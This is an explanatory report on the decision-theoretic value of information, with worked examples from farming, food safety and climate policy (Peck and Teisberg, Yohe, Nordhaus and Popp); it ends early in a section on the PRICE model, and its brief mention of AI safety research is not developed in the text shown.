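# What Better Information Is Worth: Estimates for Climate Science and for AI Safety Research

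## How the value of information is calculated

The value of information is a measure from decision theory of how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the person making it learns something relevant beforehand. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer brought the method into wide use in the 1960s, and analysts have since applied it to weather forecasts, medical treatments, food safety and satellite data. In the early 1990s, economists in climate science began using it to estimate what it would be worth to know how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, or how much harm the warming will do. Their estimates range from under a billion dollars to over ten trillion. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence raises the same kind of question, such as what it would be worth to know whether a system is dangerous before releasing it, but that field has no established set of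 comparable estimates.

### A decision, a prior and a payoff

The calculation requires a set of options, an uncertain quantity that affects their payoffs, and the payoff of each option at each value of that quantity. It also requires a *prior*, the probabilities the decision-maker assigns to those values before receiving new information.

Macauley (2005) reproduces a textbook case in *The Value of Information*. A farmer has a crop worth $50,000. Harvesting all of it today costs $10,000 and leaves him $40,000 whatever the weather. Harvesting half today and half tomorrow costs $2,500 a day and leaves him $45,000, but if heavy rain falls tomorrow, he loses the second half and is left with $22,500. If the probability of heavy rain is p, splitting the harvest pays 45,000 − 22,500p dollars on average, which is more than the safe $40,000 if p is below about 22%.

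With a perfect forecast, the farmer harvests everything today if rain is coming and waits if it is not, so before he hears the forecast he can expect 40,000p + 45,000(1 − p). The value of the forecast is this sum minus what he would have expected without it. For a farmer who puts the chance of rain at 20%, that is $44,000 minus $40,500, or $3,500. The value peaks at nearly $3,900 when p is 22%, where his options have equal expected payoffs. It falls to zero when he is already certain of rain or certain of a dry day, even if he is wrong, because the calculation uses his own probabilities.

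In general form, with d for the decision, θ for the uncertain quantity and E for an average over the prior, the *expected value of perfect information* is

E[ max over d of payoff(d, θ) ] − max over d of E[ payoff(d, θ) ]

The two terms take a maximum and an average in opposite orders. In the first, the decision-maker learns θ and then picks the best option, and the results are averaged over every value of θ she might learn. In the second, she must pick the single option that does best on average, without knowing θ.

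Most research does not reveal θ. It yields a result x, such as a measurement or a test score, which is related to θ but can mislead. The *expected value of imperfect information* replaces knowledge of θ with the revised probabilities that follow from x:

E over x of [ max over d of E[ payoff(d, θ) given x ] ] − max over d of E[ payoff(d, θ) ]

Suppose the farmer's forecast predicts rain before 80% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. With a prior of 20%, he has a 0.24 probability of receiving a prediction of rain. Bayes' rule would then raise his probability of rain to 67%, so he would harvest at once. He has a 0.76 probability of receiving a dry forecast, which would lower his probability of rain to 5%, so he would wait. Averaged over the two possible predictions, he expects $42,900. The forecast is therefore worth $2,400 to him, about two-thirds of what a perfect one would be worth. The same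 forecast is worth nothing to a neighbour who puts the chance of rain at 2%. A prediction of rain would raise her probability only to 14%, below the 22% at which she would change her plans, so she waits either way. A perfect forecast would still be worth $350 to her.

For someone who decides optimally, free information never has negative value, because she can ignore it, and the value of perfect information is the most that any study of θ can be worth. Both statements depend on the second term in the formulas, which assumes that without the information she would choose the best option given her prior. If she would instead follow a worse *default policy*, the calculated value can be very different.

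Macauley notes that such studies often find smaller values than people expect, and quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who wrote in 1986 that the value of weather and climate information was "not zero, but it is not enormous, either". She explains that the value depends on what people can do with what they learn. Better storm forecasts do little for people who have no means of acting on them. Better flood maps do little for homeowners whose losses federal insurance will cover anyway. A household radon test can remove nearly all uncertainty and still be worth little if the household has few remedies.

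### Beliefs move, but not in a direction anyone can foresee

*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) gives the most careful treatment of the mathematics for the purposes of this report. It begins with a consequence of Bayes' rule, that the probabilities a person expects to hold after seeing the evidence equal those she holds now.

Let f(θ) be the prior and g(x|θ) the probability of result x if the true value is θ. Once x is known, the revised probability (the *posterior*) is f(θ)g(x|θ)/h(x), where h(x) is the overall probability of seeing x. If we average the posterior over all possible results, weighting each by h(x), the h(x) cancels and the g(x|θ) terms sum to one, leaving the prior, f(θ). In the farmer's case, a 24% chance of moving to 67% and a 76% chance of moving to 5% average out to the 20% he started with.

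A person can therefore expect to learn something without being able to predict which way it will change her estimate. If she could predict the direction, her prior should already reflect it. For example, a climate scientist who believes that the next decade of research will probably raise her estimate of future warming should raise it now.

On average, research narrows the spread of the probability distribution. The variance of the prior equals the variance expected to remain after the study plus the variance of the posterior mean, which is the best estimate after the study. An informative study leaves little variance, so the best estimate is likely to move some distance from where it began. A weak study leaves the best estimate roughly in place, so it will rarely change a decision that depends on that estimate. A particular result can still increase the variance, and the IPCC (2007), the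 United Nations' panel on climate science, observed in its Fourth Assessment Report that new knowledge at times increases uncertainty.

### When more uncertainty raises the value, and when it does not

Greater uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give one example in which it does and a second, almost identical, in which it does not.

In the first, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −s and s. One option pays 0 and the other pays 1 − θ. Without information the second option is better, since θ averages zero and the option therefore pays 1 on average. With perfect information the decision-maker takes the second option whenever θ is below 1 and the first otherwise. If s is 1 or less, θ never exceeds 1, the choice never changes and the information is worthless. For s above 1, working out the two averages gives a value of

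s/4 + 1/(4s) − 1/2

which rises steadily with s. An analyst who believes that s is 2 when it is really 4 will put the value at 0.125 instead of 0.5625. If she believes that s is 1 or less, she will conclude that there is nothing worth learning.

The second example changes only the risky option, which now pays 1 − θ². This payoff is high when θ is near zero and low when θ is far from zero in either direction. Again, the information is worth nothing for s up to 1. As s grows from 1 to √3 (about 1.73), the value of the information rises according to the formula 2/(3s) + s²/3 − 1. Past √3, the value is 2/(3s), which falls as s grows.

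| Half-width of the prior, s | Value of perfect information, payoff 1 − θ | Value of perfect information, payoff 1 − θ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 1.73 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.07 |

The value of information peaks at √3, where the decision-maker switches her choice. Below √3, she takes the risky option by default, and information can help her avoid its losses. Above √3, she takes the safe option by default, and information helps only if it reveals that θ lies between −1 and 1, which becomes less likely as the prior widens. An analyst who understates her uncertainty in that range therefore overstates the value of research.

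There is no general rule, but in the large class of problems where payoffs are straight-line functions of the uncertain quantity, a wider spread around the same average never lowers the value of information. Hammitt and Shlyakhter argue that many health risks come close to meeting this condition, since expected harm is roughly proportional to quantities such as a chemical's toxicity and concentration. Climate economics has no such guarantee, because harm in its models is usually not a straight-line function of warming.

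### Four factors, and an example from food safety

Calculating these averages in full takes effort, so it helps to know in advance what affects them. In *Research Planning for Food Safety*, Hammitt and Cave (1991) treat research as valuable to the extent that it lets governments, producers and consumers change their behaviour for the better. Hammitt and Shlyakhter take four factors from that work. *Uncertainty* is how much there is to learn about a quantity, and *informativeness* is how much of that uncertainty a feasible study would remove. *Promise* combines the chance that the results will be persuasive enough to change the decision with the gain if they do. When a decision depends on several unknowns, *relevance* is the degree to which not knowing the quantity being studied leaves the choice in doubt.

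Their example is dichloromethane, a solvent that producers used to decaffeinate coffee until worries about cancer led them to switch. A typical drinker's excess cancer risk is the product of three uncertain numbers: how much decaffeinated coffee she drinks, how much solvent remains in it, and how potent a carcinogen the solvent is. A regulator can permit or prohibit the solvent. If she prohibits it, producers use a substitute with an expected lifetime risk of 8.3 in a million. The solvent's expected risk is 21 in a million, so on present information the regulator should prohibit it.

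A small chance that the solvent is very potent raises that average. The median estimate of its risk is only about 0.15 in a million, and on the stated probabilities there is roughly a 90% chance that it is safer than the substitute. Perfect information would therefore usually lead the regulator to lift the ban, and it would prevent 6.8 cancers per million drinkers on average. Knowing the potency alone would prevent 6.4.

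Nobody can learn potency perfectly, so Hammitt and Shlyakhter also estimate the value of research that measures each factor with some error. The table lists spreads and errors in powers of ten, so a 1 means a factor of ten.

| Factor | Spread of the prior | Value of perfect information (cancers avoided per million) | Assumed measurement error | Value of the research (cancers avoided per million) |
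|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee consumption | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Solvent concentration | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Carcinogenic potency | 1.25 | 6.4 | 10 | 0.0065 |

Potency is the most valuable factor to know (6.4 × 10⁻⁶ per drinker) but the least valuable to study (6.5 × 10⁻⁹), a drop of about a thousandfold. The value drops because, under the formula for combining a measurement with a prior and with the assumed errors, a study of potency removes only between 1 and 2% of the variance in that factor. A study of consumption removes about 86% of the variance in consumption, and a study of concentration removes half of the variance in concentration. Concentration is the most valuable factor to study because it is both fairly uncertain and fairly easy to measure.

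The potency result is tentative because Hammitt and Shlyakhter call their error figures illustrative, and an error of ten orders of magnitude is close to no measurement at all. A better assay could restore potency to first place. The example still shows that the value of perfect information is a poor guide to which study to fund, because it does not account for what a study can achieve. It also shows that the values of separate pieces of information do not add up to the value of the whole. The three figures for perfect information sum to 8.2, while knowing the total risk would be worth 6.8.

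The value of information about the solvent depends on how promising the substitute is. If the substitute's risk were ten times lower, the value of perfect information about the solvent would drop from 6.8 to 0.49 in a million, and if it were a hundred times lower, to 0.027 in a million. With such a safe alternative, almost nothing the regulator could learn about the solvent would persuade her to permit it. The value is greatest when the two options look equally risky, as in the farmer's coin-flip.

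### What an overconfident prior does to the answer

These calculations all take the prior as given, but people, including experts, tend to state priors that are too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite studies in which people gave ranges that they thought were 98% certain to contain the true value, and the truth fell outside 20 to 45% of the time. Similarly, new measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light should differ from the old value by more than 2.3 reported standard deviations about 2% of the time, but they do so 10 to 40% of the time. Weather forecasters do much better, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to long practice on similar cases with quick feedback. People who forecast long-run climate damage don't get that kind of practice.

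To see how much this matters, they used 382 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990, which the Department of Energy had issued in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each forecast gave a reference value, a high value and a low value. They treated the high and low values as one standard deviation from the reference value, and assumed that the loss from acting on a forecast grows with the square of its error. Under that assumption, the value of perfect information is the average squared error, measured here in these standard deviations. A planner who trusted the stated ranges and assumed normally distributed errors would have calculated a value of 1, whereas the value calculated from the actual errors was 668.

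That number is large mainly because of a few cases. Squaring the errors gives heavy weight to large misses, and the 67 forecasts that were off by more than ten times their stated margin account for about 98% of the total. Without them, the realised value falls to about 15 times what the normal prior implied. The Department also never said what probability its ranges were meant to cover, and if it intended them as scenarios, calling them overconfident is a little unfair. Fifteen is therefore the more cautious figure, but for many purposes the extreme misses are the ones that matter, and a planner can't identify and exclude them in advance.

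Hammitt and Shlyakhter's remedy is a prior with heavier tails, which treats the true spread as an unknown multiple of the stated one. When they based that multiple on past errors in energy and population forecasts, the implied value rose from 1 to 14.6. That is still almost 50 times smaller than 668, but with the extreme cases excluded it is within a factor of about 1.5 of the realised value. They add that the value of information is probably more sensitive to surprises than the best decision is. A rough prior may therefore be good enough for choosing a policy but still lead to a badly wrong estimate of the value of research that could change it.

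### From a single choice to climate policy

Unlike the coffee regulator, who chooses once, governments set climate policy over many decades, and the payoff depends on how an economy, its emissions and the atmosphere affect one another. Economists calculate that payoff with an *integrated assessment model*, which joins these parts in a single set of equations. One of the earliest for climate was DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy), which Nordhaus first published in 1992. *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming* describes its revisions up to 2017.

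Most of these models follow much the same steps. Production yields income and emits carbon dioxide. A carbon-cycle component calculates how much of the gas stays in the air, and a climate component converts that into warming. A *damage function* then converts warming into lost income. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* (Mori and Shiogama, 2018) uses a model in which, as in DICE, the loss grows with the square of the temperature rise, so the second degree of warming reduces income by three times as much as the first. The models then search for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives the best total over the whole period, usually giving later gains less weight than earlier ones.

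Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) note in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks* that technologically detailed models look for the cheapest way to stay within a fixed target, such as 2°C, instead of weighing costs against damage. In those models, information is valuable because it shows how much effort the target requires.

The unknown in these studies is most often *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. For years the IPCC gave its range as 1.5 to 4.5°C, and Gasser and colleagues observe that the range has narrowed little over the panel's six reports. Turning such a range into a prior is not straightforward, and the choice of method alone can determine how much there seems to be left to learn. Hammitt and Shlyakhter combined the judgments of 16 climate experts, most of them close to the IPCC's range, in two ways. A simple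 average put most of the probability between 1 and 5°C. A Bayesian combination put all of it between 0.7 and 1.0°C, because one expert had ruled out anything higher and that method gives zero probability to any value that even one expert rules out. Without that expert, the same method gave a 98% probability of a value between 1.6 and 2.8°C.

Time adds a further complication, since what a government should do now depends on whether it will know more later. Mori and Shiogama, following work that Alan Manne and Richard Richels published in 1992, set out three cases:

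- *Learn, then act*: the decision-maker knows the true climate sensitivity from the start and follows the path that suits it.
- *Single stage*: she knows only the probabilities, and must choose one path for the whole period.
- *Act, then learn*: she follows one path until a set *resolution date*, then learns more and can change course.

The value of perfect information is the expected result in the first case minus the expected result in the second. The value of learning partway through is the expected result in the third case minus that in the second.

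A small invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a country must cut emissions over two periods by 10 units if the climate is sensitive and by 2 units if it is not, and it thinks the two cases equally likely. The cost in each period is the square of that period's cuts, so splitting the cuts evenly is cheapest. A country that knows the answer at the start cuts 5 units in each period if the climate is sensitive and 1 unit in each if it is not, at an average cost of 26. A country that never learns must prepare for the worse case, and pays 50. A country that learns between the two periods does best to cut 3.3 units first, then another 6.7 if the climate is sensitive and nothing more if it is not, at an average cost of about 33. Knowing at the start is therefore worth 24 to a country that would otherwise never learn, but only about 7 to one that would otherwise learn between the periods.

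The first-period cut of 3.3 is a *hedging policy*, the best policy while uncertainty remains, given that it can change later. If the climate proves insensitive, the country will have cut more than it needed to, and if the climate proves sensitive, catching up will be expensive. The cut is larger than the average of the two ideal first steps, which is 3.

Economists disagree about how much uncertainty should change actual climate policy. Yohe's *Hedging and tolerable windows* reports that EMF-14, a 1990s comparison of several models, found that hedging added only a small premium to the best carbon tax, even with unlikely catastrophes included. Gasser and colleagues find a large effect. When they required a single policy for 600 equally likely versions of the Earth system, the best carbon price for 2030 was $425 a tonne. That was higher than 99% of the best prices they found by solving each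 version separately, as if it were known to be true. Their calculation assumes that nobody learns anything later, so it corresponds to the single-stage case, where mistakes are permanent and caution is most valuable. They expect that allowing for learning would give a result between their two sets, but they doubt that learning would come fast enough to change the 2030 price much.

Webster shows in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* that the prospect of learning can make the best policy today either looser or stricter, depending on which mistakes are harder to undo. That prospect is therefore not in itself a reason to wait.

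Most studies greatly simplify how learning happens. According to *Sequential climate change policy*, they typically allow two decisions at fixed dates and resolve the uncertainty at the second, whereas real governments revise their policies repeatedly as science and technology change. In these two-decision models, the economist chooses both the date when the uncertainty is resolved and the policy that the world is assumed to follow until then.

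## The first climate estimates: Peck and Teisberg, and Yohe

Peck and Teisberg (1993), in *Global Warming Uncertainties and the Value of Information*, found that the value of climate information depends on when it arrives and what policy governments follow until then. If governments hedge as well as they can, it matters fairly little whether the answer comes now or in twenty years. If they would otherwise follow a bad policy, and an early answer would stop them, that answer may be worth up to a thousand times as much. Yohe (1996), in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change*, then estimated the dollar value of information when governments hedge well against two unlikely but severe possibilities.

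### Peck and Teisberg's decision tree

Stephen Peck worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body, and Thomas Teisberg worked at a consultancy. They first used their integrated assessment model, CETA (Carbon Emissions Trajectory Assessment), to see how the best path of emission controls shifts when the model's parameters change. Learning more about a parameter that hardly affects the best path has little value. They then used CETA to calculate the payoffs in a simple decision tree.

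A decision tree is a diagram that branches wherever the decision-maker makes a choice or chance settles an uncertain quantity. The order of the branchings shows what she knows when she chooses. If the uncertainty ends early, the chance branching comes first, so she learns how strongly the climate will warm and how much the warming will cost before she chooses an emissions path. If it ends late, she must choose a policy for the first few decades before she learns the answer, and then choose one for the remaining years. The analyst runs the model along every branch and works backwards from the ends, taking an average at each chance branching and the best option at each choice. The value of learning early is the difference between the two trees' results, which is the gap between "learn, then act" and "act, then learn" described in the previous section.

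Peck and Teisberg reached three conclusions about a world that follows the best policy available to it while it is uncertain.

Resolving the uncertainty eventually, instead of never, was worth much more than the research budgets of the time. For the imaginary country in the previous section, never learning cost 50 and learning between the two periods cost about 33, so eventual learning was worth about 17. A value well above the research budget does not prove that a bigger budget would pay for itself, because the research may not resolve the uncertainty.

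Learning how much harm a given amount of warming does was worth almost as much as learning how much warming there will be. A programme that studied only the physical climate would therefore miss much of the value.

Learning the answer immediately was not worth much more than learning it within about twenty years. Peck and Teisberg concluded that there was time to plan a research programme carefully and carry it out. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air over many decades, so a world that hedges well for twenty years ends up fairly close to where it would have been with perfect knowledge, and it can then correct its course.

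This last conclusion depends on the answer arriving within twenty years and on governments following the best hedging policy in the meantime. More than thirty years later, the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity has narrowed little, as Gasser and colleagues observe. Peck and Teisberg's fourth finding concerns what happens when governments do not follow that policy.

### When governments would not hedge

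For example, the same imaginary country pays an average of 26 with early knowledge and about 33 with the best hedge, so early knowledge is worth about 7.

Suppose the government waits for proof and cuts nothing in the first period. In the second period it must cut 10 units if the climate is sensitive, at a cost of 100, or 2 units if it is not, at a cost of 4, so it pays 52 on average. Early knowledge would save this government 26, although it would learn the same thing as the hedging government. Suppose instead that the government fears the worst and cuts all 10 units in the first period. It pays 100 whether or not the climate is sensitive, and early knowledge would save it 74.

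| First-period policy without early knowledge | Average cost | Value of early knowledge | Share of that value that hedging alone would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 3.3 units (the best hedge) | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Cut nothing | 52 | 26 | 19 |
| Cut 10 units | 100 | 74 | 67 |

In general, the value of early knowledge to a government with a given default policy is

[ payoff with early knowledge − payoff with the best hedge ] + [ payoff with the best hedge − payoff with the default policy ]

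The first bracket is the value of information in the usual sense, and it is 7 in every row of the table. The second bracket is the cost of following a bad policy. A government could save that amount by switching to the hedge, without learning anything new.

In this example, the bad policies raise the value of early knowledge by factors of about 4 and 10. Peck and Teisberg found that the factor could be as high as about 1,000, which is possible because the first bracket can be very small. The waste from a mistaken policy tends to grow with the square of the mistake. As emission cuts go further past the ideal, more units cost more than they are worth, and the average loss on each grows. A policy that is 32 times as far from the ideal therefore wastes about 1,000 times as much. When a good hedge is close to the ideal, a bad policy does not have to be very extreme to be 32 times as far away.

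To claim the larger figure, an analyst has to argue that governments are likely to choose the bad policy and keep it until the late answer arrives, and that the early answer would stop them. If a scientific result had only a 1% chance of changing the policy, a thousandfold gain would shrink to about tenfold. If governments would ignore the result, it would be worth nothing. There may also be cheaper ways to stop a bad policy than resolving the science, such as persuading governments to hedge.

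Shlyakhter, Valverde and Wilson (1995), in *Integrated Risk Analysis of Global Climate Change*, offer some evidence on both parts of the prediction. They listed six modest measures that other scientists had proposed, such as using energy more efficiently and planting trees to absorb carbon, and observed that the United States was taking none of them. Congress had rejected a rise in energy prices in 1993. This inaction suggests that the default policy of the time was not the best hedge. They also thought that governments might agree on much stricter measures if researchers narrowed the uncertainties and showed that carbon dioxide was already warming the planet, but this is only a conjecture.

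Shlyakhter and colleagues also describe an earlier calculation by Manne and Richels, who proposed in 1991 that governments act, learn and then decide again every ten years. In their calculation, a study that showed which of three scenarios was correct might be worth as much as $100 billion, while a study that left all three equally likely would be worth nothing. Critics replied that this approach makes sense only if someone does something useful between decisions. The objection applies equally to Peck and Teisberg's twenty years. Postponing a decision has no merit if no one uses the time to do research, develop alternatives to fossil fuels or build political agreement.

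### Risks of large losses

Peck and Teisberg (1996), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information with Stochastic Losses from Global Warming*, used CETA-R, a new version of the model in which climate change brings risks of large losses. Their first study had not treated the harm from warming as a matter of chance events. In CETA-R, three key parameters could each be high or low, which gives eight possible states of the world. Peck and Teisberg worked out the best policy for a decision-maker who knows which state she is in and for one who does not, and then estimated the benefit of finding out sooner.

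The best policy under uncertainty was similar to the best policy in the mildest case, when all three parameters are low. This can happen if the severe states are unlikely, or if policymakers will have time to tighten the policy after learning that one of them is true. The result agrees with EMF-14, the 1990s comparison of climate-economy models, which also found a small hedging premium.

The value of learning immediately rose sharply with the length of the delay it avoided. The low premium in the 1993 study therefore applies to a delay of about twenty years and may not hold for longer ones.

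### Yohe's two extremes

Gary Yohe, an economist at Wesleyan University, had already published a formal method for valuing climate information. His 1991 paper, *Uncertainty, climate change and the economic value of information*, applied it to Long Beach Island in New Jersey, where planners had to consider how to protect property from a rising sea. Their decision depended on when the sea would cross a critical height. Research that told them whether this would happen early or late would be valuable only if the best response differed between the two cases. Yohe distinguished such research from gradual learning, which only changes how likely an early crossing seems.

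His 1996 paper covers the whole world. Most economic studies of the more likely climate outcomes had found little reason for large early cuts in emissions. Many researchers worried that these studies might have missed some unlikely event that would make human life permanently worse. A working group of EMF-14 therefore asked modellers to calculate how much insurance against extreme outcomes would be worth buying.

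The group took its extremes from surveys of experts:

- *High climate sensitivity.* In the survey, the average of the top 5% of the distribution was 2.3°C above the median. Yohe added this to his base value of 2.5°C, which gave 4.8°C.
- *High damages.* The average of the top 5% of the distribution was 7.8 times the median. Yohe's base value was a loss of 1.6% of world output from 3°C of warming, so the high value was 12.48%.

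Each extreme had a 5% probability. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

Yohe used his own Connecticut model, CONN, which combines a model of the energy economy that he and Nordhaus developed in 1983 with the climate and damage equations of DICE. Each year, CONN sets the carbon tax equal to the expected future damage from emitting one more tonne, discounted to the present, instead of searching for the best policy over all years at once. Yohe reports that the results on his median emissions path came reasonably close to those of DICE. The shortcut still adds some error, because a hedge that is not quite optimal makes early information look slightly more valuable than it is.

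He then compared two cases. In the first, policymakers learn in 1995 whether the extreme is true and set the tax to match. In the second, they know only the probabilities, so they set a single hedging tax until 2020, when they learn the truth and adjust it. The value of the information is the difference in net benefit between the two cases, weighted by the probabilities. Net benefit here is the climate damage avoided minus the economic waste caused by the tax.

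Yohe calls this difference the expected value of perfect information, but it is narrower than the quantity defined in the previous section. Because the truth becomes known in 2020 either way, his figures measure only the value of learning it 25 years earlier.

He discounted future welfare at 3% a year, the *rate of time preference*. To discount goods, he added the growth rate of consumption per person. If that growth is 1.5% a year, goods are discounted at 4.5%, and a dollar of damage in 2100 counts for about a cent in 1995. Nearly all of the value of better information therefore comes from avoiding mistakes whose effects appear within a few decades.

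The table gives Yohe's results for the median emissions path, in 1990 dollars. Taxes are per tonne of carbon, so they are about 3.7 times as high as the equivalent taxes per tonne of carbon dioxide. If policymakers knew that neither extreme was true, the best tax in 2020 would be $8.07.

| Extreme case | Probability | Best tax in 2020 if policymakers know that it is true | Hedging tax in 2020 | Value of knowing in 1995 instead of 2020 |
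|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 5% | $15.67 | $9.02 | $0.7 billion |
| High damages | 5% | $60.15 | $18.49 | $19.7 billion |
| Both, if independent | 0.25% | $120.73 | $13.71 | $5.29 billion |
| Both, if perfectly correlated | 5% | $120.73 | $24.98 | $91.3 billion |

These are one-off sums in present value. The $19.7 billion for damages is nearly 0.1% of 1990 world output, and the $91.3 billion is about 0.43%.

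A 1-in-400 chance of both extremes raises the 2020 tax by 70%, from $8.07 to $13.71 a tonne, although the probability-weighted average of the two ideal taxes is only about $8.35. Yohe remarks that the hedge is out of proportion to the small probability. The increase is still less than $6 a tonne, and he calls the policy modest.

After 2020, a policy that was too strict is easier to correct than one that was too lax. If neither extreme is true, the tax drops from $13.71 to $11.08 by 2030, close to the $11.46 that would have applied all along. If both are true, it jumps to $210 to make up for the earlier lax policy, well above the $163 that would have been enough if policymakers had known from the start.

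The carbon dioxide figures help explain why the sums are small compared with the total stakes. On the median path, the concentration in 2020 reaches 429 parts per million with no policy and about 420 under the strictest hedge in the table. When the uncertainty is resolved in 2020, the atmosphere is therefore much the same whichever policy the world has followed, and most of the important decisions are still to come.

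### Why damages outweigh sensitivity

Knowing about damages is worth 28 times as much as knowing about sensitivity, even though each extreme has a 5% probability. One reason is that damages had a much longer tail in the surveys. The high value for damages is 7.8 times the base value, compared with less than twice for sensitivity.

Another reason is that high sensitivity takes time to cause harm, because the oceans delay the warming. Without any emissions policy, Yohe's median path leads to 2.28°C of warming by 2100 in the base case and 3.51°C with high sensitivity. Losses grow with the square of the warming, so they rise from about 0.9% of output to about 2.1%. High damages multiply the loss at every temperature from the start. They bring it to about 6.2% of output in 2100, even though there is slightly less warming because the poorer economy emits less.

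The best tax in 2010 is $4.18 in the base case, $7.37 if policymakers know that sensitivity is high, and $32.95 if they know that damages are high. A government that hedges against high sensitivity sets a tax that year within $2 of the best tax, whether or not sensitivity proves high. A government that hedges against high damages charges $9.93, which is about $23 too low if damages prove high.

The waste grows roughly with the square of these gaps. Squaring the gap between the 2010 hedging tax and each ideal tax, and weighting the squares by their probabilities, gives about 1.7 for sensitivity and 58 for damages. The ratio is 34, not far from the 28 in Yohe's full calculation. The same rough method gives 14 for both extremes at 0.25% and 173 for both at 5%, so it also ranks all four cases correctly.

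Yohe's ranking differs greatly from that of Peck and Teisberg, who found the costs of warming slightly less important than its extent. The results need not conflict, because the value of learning a quantity depends on how uncertain it is to begin with, and Yohe's experts disagreed far more about damages than about sensitivity. Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, also placed damages among the most important unknowns. But Yohe's ranking depends on a survey, and different experts could have produced a shorter tail for damages or a longer one for sensitivity.

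### Why correlation matters

When two uncertainties are correlated, learning about one changes the probabilities of the other. If high sensitivity and high damages each have a 5% chance, the chance of both is 0.25% when they are independent and 5% when they always occur together.

Correlation between high climate sensitivity and high damages matters because the two multiply each other's effects. On the unregulated median path, they together cause a loss of about 13% of output in 2100, compared with 2.1% for high sensitivity alone and 6.2% for high damages alone. The expected loss in 2100 across all the combinations is about 1.3% of output if the extremes are independent and about 1.5% if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation therefore raises the expected loss only modestly, but more of that loss comes from a single disastrous case for which the best policy is very different.

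In Yohe's comparison, the probability of the joint extreme rises by a factor of 20, and the value of information rises by a factor of 17, from $5.29 billion to $91.3 billion. The value rises a little less than the probability because governments respond to the greater danger with a higher hedging tax, which leaves them better prepared if the danger proves real.

The factor of 17 exaggerates the effect of correlation on the value of knowing everything. Yohe compares the base case with one extreme case at a time, so his $5.29 billion applies to a world in which either both extremes are true or neither is. If the extremes are independent, high damages might also occur alone, and Yohe values early knowledge of that case at $19.7 billion. A calculation that included every combination would probably give somewhat over $20 billion. Perfect correlation would then raise the value by a factor of four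 or five. This is still a large effect, and an analyst who studied each uncertainty separately would miss it.

Yohe doubted that climate sensitivity and damages are strongly correlated, since he found it hard to think of a reason why they would be. He defined damages as the loss from a fixed 3°C of warming, and a more sensitive climate reaches 3°C sooner without making 3°C more harmful. He therefore treated high damages alone as the most important case for policy, one that would justify a tax of about $3.50 to $5 a tonne in 2000, rising to between $17 and $19 in 2020. However, a modest correlation would be enough to change which danger matters most. A 1% chance of both high sensitivity and high damages would justify nearly the same tax as a 5% chance of high damages alone.

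### Other emissions paths

The median path gives the lowest values of the seven paths Yohe examined. He varied four factors: population growth, technical progress in energy supply, the rate at which fossil fuels become scarce and expensive, and the ease of replacing them with other energy. Setting each factor high, middle or low gives 81 combinations, which he grouped into the seven representative paths. The values in the table are in billions of 1990 dollars.

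| Probability of the path | Carbon emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Ease of replacing fossil fuels | High sensitivity, 5% | High damages, 5% | Both, perfectly correlated, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 7.8 | High | 1.2 | 38.6 | 94.8 |
| 13% | 15.6 | High | 2.0 | 48.6 | 164.5 |
| 23% (median path) | 20.2 | Middle | 0.7 | 19.7 | 91.3 |
| 19% | 28.7 | Middle | 1.0 | 31.7 | 124.2 |
| 9% | 43.4 | Low | 0.9 | 30.6 | 107.2 |
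| 5% | 48.9 | Low | 1.2 | 37.2 | 136.5 |
| 4% | 59.9 | Low | 1.5 | 48.9 | 164.8 |

The probability-weighted average value of early knowledge across the seven paths is about $1.1 billion for sensitivity, $34 billion for damages and $115 billion for both if they are perfectly correlated. The figures for the median path therefore understate Yohe's results, by about 40% for damages.

Information about damages is worth nearly twice as much on the lowest emissions path as on the median path. Among paths where fossil fuels are equally easy to replace, information is worth more when emissions are higher. But it is also worth more when fossil fuels are easier to replace, because a carbon tax then changes behaviour more. A tax at the wrong level causes a larger misdirected shift between fuels, so there is more to gain from correcting it.

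### What a bad default would add to Yohe's figures

Yohe insists that the value of information be measured against the best possible hedging, so all of his figures leave out the cost of a bad default policy. Squaring the gaps in the 2010 tax gives a rough estimate of how much that cost could add to the value of information, if early knowledge would end the bad policy.

Early knowledge about sensitivity would be worth about 11 times as much to a world with no carbon tax until 2020 as to a hedging world, but early knowledge about damages would be worth only about 1.2 times as much. For a world that charged $100 a tonne in 2010, the factors are about 5,000 for sensitivity and about 150 for damages. These factors are very approximate, because they cover a single year and leave out the cost of catching up later.

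Yohe's results are so lopsided because the best taxes in the model are low. When the ideal tax is likely to be about $4, a tax of zero cannot be far wrong, and only a policy that is much too strict can waste thousands of times as much as the hedge. If the ideal price were high, like the $425 a tonne that Gasser and colleagues calculated for 2030, doing nothing would be the costly mistake, and evidence that ended the inaction would be worth far more than the usual calculation implies.

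## Nordhaus and Popp's estimate with the PRICE model

Yohe valued early knowledge of two quantities, the climate's sensitivity and the harm from warming. In 1997, Nordhaus and Popp applied the calculation to a wider set of geophysical and economic unknowns. They estimated that better information is worth between $1 billion and $2 billion for each year sooner it arrives. Two of these unknowns, the damage from climate change and the cost of reducing emissions, accounted for 75% of the value of better information.

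### From one future to many

*Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming* points out that Nordhaus's earlier model, DICE, has no probabilistic structure. Every parameter has a single value, so the model has one best path and a planner has nothing to learn. PRICE is a probabilistic extension of such models.

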